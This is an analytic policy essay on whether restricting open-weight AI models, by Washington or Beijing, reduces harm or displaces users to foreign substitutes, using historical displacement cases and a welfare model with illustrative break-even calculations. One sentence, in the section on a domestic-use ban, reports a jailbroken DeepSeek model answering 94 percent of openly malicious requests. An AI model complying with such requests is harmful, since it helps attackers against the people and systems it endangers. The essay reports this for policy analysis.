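The Chinese government may restrict open weights before the American government does. TNW's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting access to the most capable models, both closed and open, including some not yet released. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) dates the news to early July. The officials also considered making the leak or theft of AI technology a national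 security offence.

Reuters' sources said that officials had decided nothing, had no timetable and might apply any limits only to future models. A panel of Chinese legal scholars has suggested three levels of regulation: a simple filing for basic tools, a security review for stronger ones and a ban on foreign access to the most sensitive. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 weeks after the talks, although it was the most capable open model for cyberattacks released by then. The companies also have commercial reasons to tighten access. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money with state support, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

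Limits of this kind would reduce s, the unrestricted suppliers' share of the market, and therefore d. With invented elasticities of 2 for supply and 0.5 for demand, d is 0.71 if Chinese and other foreign developers supply 60 percent of the market. If Beijing withdrew most of the Chinese models and the share fell to 15 percent, d would be 0.38. The two governments' decisions may also affect each other. An American ban would make China the main source of new open models. This would give Beijing more influence abroad if it kept them open and more leverage if it threatened to close them.

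A Chinese limit on future models would not remove the weights of GLM-5.3 from circulation, because Z.ai published them under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify them. Attackers could keep using them as long as they remained useful for breaking into systems. But software changes and defenders improve, so those copies would become less useful unless someone outside both countries' rules trained a successor.

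## What the cases share, how model weights differ, and a worked estimate

Chinese laboratories could replace most restricted American releases within months, but nobody knows how many users would switch to the Chinese models or how much harm those users would do. The best available evidence is what happened after other restrictions.

| Restriction | Share replaced (d) | How soon | Was the replacement worse? |
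|---|---|---|---|
| Extra police patrols | Near or below 0 for violence, probably higher for property crime | Within months | No, less serious crimes in Bogotá |
| Reddit forum bans | 0.13–0.48 of users, 0.90–1.15 of posts | Almost at once | Yes for one forum, unclear for the other |
| Alcohol prohibition | About 0.3 at first, then 0.6–0.7 (0.8 on Warburton's estimate) | Several years | Yes, because of poisoned alcohol |
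| Coca eradication | About 1 in 1995–2000, about 0.2 by area in 2000–05 | Up to five years | Unclear |
| Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | Low at first, then close to 1 | 4 months for price, up to 18 for hospital admissions | Unclear |
| Limits on cold medicines | Probably about 1 | No visible shortage | No, for American towns |
| Reformulated OxyContin | Perhaps 0.2 of users | About a month | Yes, enough to cancel the deaths prevented |
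| Australian gun reforms | 0.04 for suicides, 0.23 for homicides (switch to handguns) | Within a few years | No clear sign |
| Encryption export limits | Unknown | Many substitutes already on sale | Depends on whose harm counts |
| Takedown of printed-gun files | About 1 for availability | Days | No, the files were identical |
| Civitai's ban on models of real people | At least 0.1 of files | About two months | No, the files were identical |
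| Shutdown of Fable 5 | Unknown | Days | Possibly, for users who chose open models |

These values of d are based on counts of different things, including users, posts, hectares and files, so their average would mean little. Replacement was complete in several cases but not in most. Quick replacement was not always large. The new Incels site, for example, appeared quickly but had a small membership.

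### What raised and lowered displacement

Displacement was highest where suppliers outside the restriction could expand cheaply. Colombian farmers had land for coca, and Mexican laboratories could already make methamphetamine in bulk. According to Brookings (2024), synthetic drugs are harder to police than plant-based ones partly because producers can choose among many ingredients. Prohibition may also have reduced drinking so little because it was cheap to evade. Miron found some support for that explanation, but also suggested that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive.

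Displacement was lower or slower where few others could supply the product. The 1995 methamphetamine shutdown worked for a while because few companies sold the ingredients. Australia's sea borders made guns hard to replace and seem to have helped with heroin too. The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* attributes the benefits of an Australian heroin shortage to geography, which let police cut supply much further than American police have managed.

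Close substitutes also raised d. A person who wants the Liberator file is just as happy with a copy from another site. OxyContin users' only substitute was heroin, which most of them apparently avoided. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that over a longer period the reformulation led illegal drug markets to grow and evolve. A restriction can therefore strengthen outside suppliers by sending them customers. If American users moved to Z.ai's hosted service, their fees could help pay for its next model, and a measurement from the first few months would miss this.

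Displacement also depended on users' motives. People who acted on impulse tended to give up, while thieves, traffickers and the most active forum members carried on elsewhere.

The argument about open weights depends on new suppliers being careless, but in these cases carelessness was seldom the main reason that a replacement did more harm. Heroin is more dangerous than a prescription pill however carefully a dealer handles it, and Mexican traffickers killed each other over territory. Bootleggers who failed to clean industrial alcohol are a better parallel, although the government had ordered it poisoned. The_Donald's new website is another, because the forum's old moderators ran it without Reddit's supervision.

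### Where the comparison with drugs and guns fails

A laboratory that publishes one adequate model supplies everyone who can run it, whereas a smuggled rifle supplies only one buyer. Displacement, d, may therefore stay near 0 until a substitute model appears and then rise to near 1. A value of 0.5 would then mean a 50 percent chance that a substitute becomes available to all users, not that half of them find one.

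It takes only one willing publisher to make a model's weights openly available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that a company can freely publish a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release. Suppose five laboratories outside a restriction could each build a model equal to the restricted one, and each has a 30 percent chance of publishing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 83 percent. But laboratories in the same country don't decide independently, because one government could stop them all.

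Someone who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, while the larger gpt-oss model fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, Kimi K3 would have been a poor substitute for someone with a single computer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in Concordia AI and Z.ai's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect hardware requirements to limit misuse of the largest open models mainly to well-resourced groups. Hosting companies weaken this barrier by renting out the models, but they can refuse customers.

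Training a frontier model is much harder to move than coca growing. A farmer can clear another hillside, whereas a laboratory needs thousands of chips that only a few companies can make. Khawam argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing, but notes that DeepSeek still built highly competitive open models. Like the methamphetamine ingredients of 1995, the chips come from few suppliers, but each year a developer needs fewer of them to reach a given level of ability.

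Existing copies of model weights persist whatever a government does next. Casper and colleagues report that people download OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Since nobody can recall those copies but a government can lift a ban that proves too strict, there is a case for caution when the evidence is unclear. That case is limited because customers who have rebuilt their products around a foreign model may not come back when the ban ends.

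Open weights also have no market price, so a demand elasticity for them has to refer to running costs, effort and quality, which can move in opposite directions. Commey cites AISI's estimates that a long run against its simulated company network would cost, at advertised prices, about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model with cheaper runs can still cost more per success if it fails more often. At hypothetical success rates of one in ten runs for Opus and one in a thousand for DeepSeek, each success would cost $850 with Opus and $1,190 with DeepSeek. The cost per successful task is probably the closest thing to a price that researchers could use.

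Developers' incentives differ from coca growers' for the same reason. Eradication raises the price of coca leaf, but an American ban would not raise the price of Z.ai's free weights, although it might bring the company more hosting customers and influence. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open release as a Chinese strategy to expand global dependence, backed by state policy and capital. A laboratory following that strategy will publish whether or not there is an American ban.

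### Adding delay to the break-even rule

The basic rule, that risk falls when d × k is below 1, leaves out the months before a substitute arrives. Let T be the time for which the withheld model would have mattered, from its planned release until newer models or better defences made it irrelevant. If the harm would have occurred at a steady rate and replacement begins after the lag L, then replacement covers only the fraction 1 − L/T of the period. Total risk falls when

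d × k × (1 − L/T) < 1.

If L = 5 months, T = 24 months and d = 1, meaning everyone eventually moves to the substitute, the fraction 1 − L/T is 0.79. If each use of the substitute is 1.2 times as harmful, the product is 0.95 and the restriction reduces risk slightly. If it is 1.5 times as harmful, the product is 1.19 and risk rises. The break-even k is 1.26.

All these inputs are illustrative. Five months is close to the measured lag for cyberattacks, but nobody has measured T, d or k for a ban on open weights. The table repeats the calculation with no lag and with half the use replaced, keeping T at 24 months.

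| d | L (months) | Break-even k | Change in risk if k = 1.2 | Change in risk if k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.26 | −5% | +19% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +20% | +50% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.53 | −53% | −41% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | −40% | −25% |

The percentages are shares of the harm that the withheld model would have done, not of all harm from AI. In these examples, halving d changes the result much more than a five-month delay does. If d is the chance of full replacement, each result is an average of two very different outcomes. With no lag, k = 1.5 and d = 0.5, withholding the model is equally likely to remove all the harm or raise it by 50 percent.

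The result also depends on T. If the model would have mattered for only 12 months, the break-even k for full replacement after five months rises to 1.71. Over five years, it falls to 1.09. T may be short for cyberattacks, because software companies can repair the flaws that a hacking model finds. Dangerous biological knowledge could remain useful for many years, in which case a five-month delay would prevent only a small share of the harm, although it might give governments time to prepare.

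The rate of harm may also vary over time. If attackers would have done 40 percent of the damage in the first five months, before companies had repaired their software, the break-even k is 1.67. If they would have done only 10 percent by then because they needed time to build tools around the model, the break-even k is 1.11.

The rule also assumes that the period of danger ends on the same date even if release is delayed, which requires defenders to prepare during the delay. If they start preparing only after an open model appears, a five-month delay postpones the whole period by five months and prevents almost nothing.

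### Who gets delayed

Commey's welfare model starts from that problem and separates three groups that the break-even rule treats as one. Sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, copy it through distillation or find a foreign one. Opportunists mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include software maintainers and small organisations, which may have few alternatives if a developer keeps its model closed.

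A laboratory in Commey's model has four options. It can keep its AI model under controlled access, give selected defenders an early copy before publishing it, immediately publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. Commey compares the options by subtracting harm from benefits, with a discount rate of 35 percent a year so that later effects count for less. The comparison also includes a one-time penalty for releasing weights, since nobody can take them back.

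Under controlled access, attackers and defenders each look for an adequate substitute. Sophisticated attackers find one at a constant rate λS, and defenders at a constant rate λD. In the baseline, these rates are 0.95 and 0.70 per year, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43.

Under Proposition 1, restriction gives attackers more discounted time with the capability than defenders if and only if λS is greater than λD. Each group has access for a share λ/(λ + ρ) of discounted time, where ρ is the discount rate. At the baseline rates, this share is 73 percent for attackers and 67 percent for defenders. Immediate release would raise both to 100 percent, so defenders would gain more time than attackers. Release could still be the worse policy, because the additional attacks could do more harm than the additional defence prevents.

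Proposition 3 gives the speed at which attackers' access to substitutes tips the balance. In a version of the model where harm rises in proportion to capability, open release looks better the faster attackers can find a substitute, because control then keeps less from them. To find the threshold, start with the net loss from release if attackers could never get a substitute. Divide it by all the harm they could do with the model, and call the result θ. If θ is between 0 and 1, release becomes better than control once λS exceeds

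ρ × θ / (1 − θ).

If θ is 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration, the threshold is 0.525 a year, so release is better if attackers would need less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. θ can be 1 or more if opportunists misuse the model heavily or if the inability to reverse a release causes a large loss. Control is then better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find another model. If θ is 0 or less, release is better even if they never find one.

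Proposition 5 concerns the head start for selected defenders. It works only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

In one of Commey's examples, a year's head start succeeds only 11 percent of the time because attackers are eight times as fast as defenders. Commey's baseline is more favourable, with defenders taking about five months on average. If attackers also take five months on average, roughly the measured lag between closed and open models, a head start of about two weeks, like the one before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, succeeds 9 percent of the time. The chance rises to 17 percent with 30 days and 44 percent with five months, but never exceeds 51 percent, however long the head start. Commey warns that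 the lag between releases is not the time a particular attacker needs to get and use a substitute, so these figures are rough.

Under the baseline assumptions, the early-access option ranks first with a welfare score of −1.067. Publishing immediately with safeguards is close behind at −1.112, followed by controlled access at −1.459 and minimal restrictions at −1.955. The best head start is 1.72 years, near the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so it should not be taken as a recommendation.

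The assumptions matter more than this ranking. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6 percent of them, early access in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. With narrower ranges for the inputs, controlled access was best in only 7.7 percent. With wider ranges it was best in 32.3 percent, close to the 33.4 percent for safeguarded open weights. These shares reflect the ranges chosen for the inputs and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

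For the middle set of ranges, controlled access was best in these percentages of combinations:

| Input | Lowest quarter of range | Highest quarter of range |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which attackers find substitutes | 25.3 | 12.9 |
| Misuse by opportunists | 2.5 | 38.2 |
| Benefits of openness | 31.5 | 6.5 |
| Risk that the controlled system itself fails | 25.8 | 12.7 |

Opportunists matter more here than sophisticated attackers' speed, which weakens any case against restriction that rests only on determined attackers finding another model. But Commey may be too optimistic about opportunists, because the baseline assumes that controlled access cuts their misuse to 4 percent of its level under minimally restricted release. That figure could be right if no comparable open model existed, but it is much too low if opportunists can download GLM-5.3 or use it through a permissive host. A higher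 figure would make controlled access look worse.

### Comparing four policies

The delay-adjusted rule gives quite different results for the four main kinds of restriction. The inputs below are again illustrative, with T at 24 months. The last column is the harm from replacement divided by the harm the policy suppresses, so a value below 1 means risk falls.

| Policy | d | k | L (months) | d × k × (1 − L/T) |
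|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral release ban, model already matched abroad | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Unilateral release ban, frontier model | 1 | 1.2 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Ban on domestic use of foreign models | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Testing, for models that fail | 1 | 1.2 | 5 | 0.95 |
| International limits | 0.4 | 1.2 | 12 | 0.24 |

The last column can't be used to rank the policies, because each policy suppresses a different amount of harm. A ban on domestic use could have a low ratio and still prevent very little harm.

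**A unilateral release ban.** If an equal foreign model already exists, an American ban does little to hinder attackers. Under Commey's model, controlled access is then better only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or lasting damage to outweigh what defenders lose. The case for a ban is stronger when the restricted AI model is ahead of every open rival, but on these inputs the gain is only 5 percent.

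Switching to hosted models could make the gain larger. Suppose the average foreign open model is 1.5 times as harmful per use as the withheld American one, and a monitored hosted model is 0.2 times as harmful. If everyone moved to foreign open models, risk would rise by 19 percent. If 30 percent of that use moved to hosted models instead, the average k would be 1.11 and risk would fall by 12 percent. Brookings objects that domestic rules penalising open weights would privilege closed systems. Privileging them may harm competition but could improve safety.

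A blanket ban would also stop American companies from publishing models that are safer than the foreign alternatives. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the government to make developing such models a national priority. The argument is strongest for models that remain safe after tampering.

**A ban on domestic use.** Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List in 2025, which would effectively have cut off unlicensed American access. Most companies that obeyed such a ban would probably move to American models, so k could be well below 1 if the aim is to protect those companies from insecure software. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes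 tests in which a jailbroken DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

The ban would do very little to stop attackers, because they would ignore it, and it could put defenders at a disadvantage. If both groups could get a capable foreign open model within five months on average, each would have access for 87 percent of discounted time in Commey's model. A ban that returned defenders to the baseline rate would reduce their share to 67 percent, while attackers' share would stay at 87 percent. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in shows how losing access could matter to defenders. Commey suggests that American providers could offer identified responders an emergency mode with fewer refusals, which would reduce the loss.

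Enforcement would be difficult too. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to a company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a derivative that an American start-up improves and someone later hosts in Europe. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much existing use is hard to track, but it sees Huawei's history as a reason to act early. Small and rural carriers kept buying Huawei equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and it worked. Removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars. A company can usually replace a model faster than a phone mast, but it may have built many products on that model by the time it has to replace it.

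A good pre-release test suppresses less ordinary activity than a ban. Suppose American companies plan ten open models, two of which would cause 90 percent of the harm. A ban stops all ten, so users of the eight safer models also have a reason to look abroad. A test that reliably identified the two dangerous models would prevent most of the harm without displacing those users. For the two models that fail, the estimate is the same as for a ban, including the risk that a foreign laboratory publishes an equivalent five months later.

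Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring all models, including Chinese open ones, to pass safety tests before entering the American market, which would treat American and foreign developers equally. A separate Just Security article judges that no Chinese model would come close to passing its standards, which also cover hidden backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. If that is right, a strict testing rule would at first amount to a ban on domestic use of Chinese models, with the same enforcement problems. But developers could gain entry by improving their models, an incentive that a ban based on nationality would not give them.

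Lawfare rejects the argument that because China won't regulate AI, the United States shouldn't either. Testing is the best support for Lawfare's position, since it can improve American releases even if no foreign developer takes part. But testing needs a standard for passing, and Tse and colleagues note that nobody has set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They want developers to use more cautious thresholds for these models than for closed ones. A testing period could also give defenders a head start, though 30 days would usually be too short at the rates used above.

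**Internationally agreed limits.** An agreement that included China would both reduce d and lengthen L. With d at 0.4 and L at 12 months, a replacement would have to be five times as harmful as the original to cancel the benefit. Sophisticated attackers would also take longer to find substitutes, which makes control more attractive by Proposition 3, but they could still steal a model.

Such an agreement would be fragile because one defector could supply everyone. If ten laboratories could build a dangerous model and each had a 95 percent chance of keeping to the limits, the chance that at least one would publish would be 40 percent, again assuming they decide independently. This is the d of 0.4 in the table. A few smugglers do much less damage to an arms embargo, since each delivers only a limited number of rifles.

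There is little agreement to build on. Özcan and colleagues point out that 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain were not among them, and the endorsement did not address the particular risks of advanced models. The framework Z.ai developed with Concordia AI is more encouraging because it adopts "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats, though it remains voluntary.

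Inspectors would at least have fewer places to watch than drug police do. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which shows up in satellite images.
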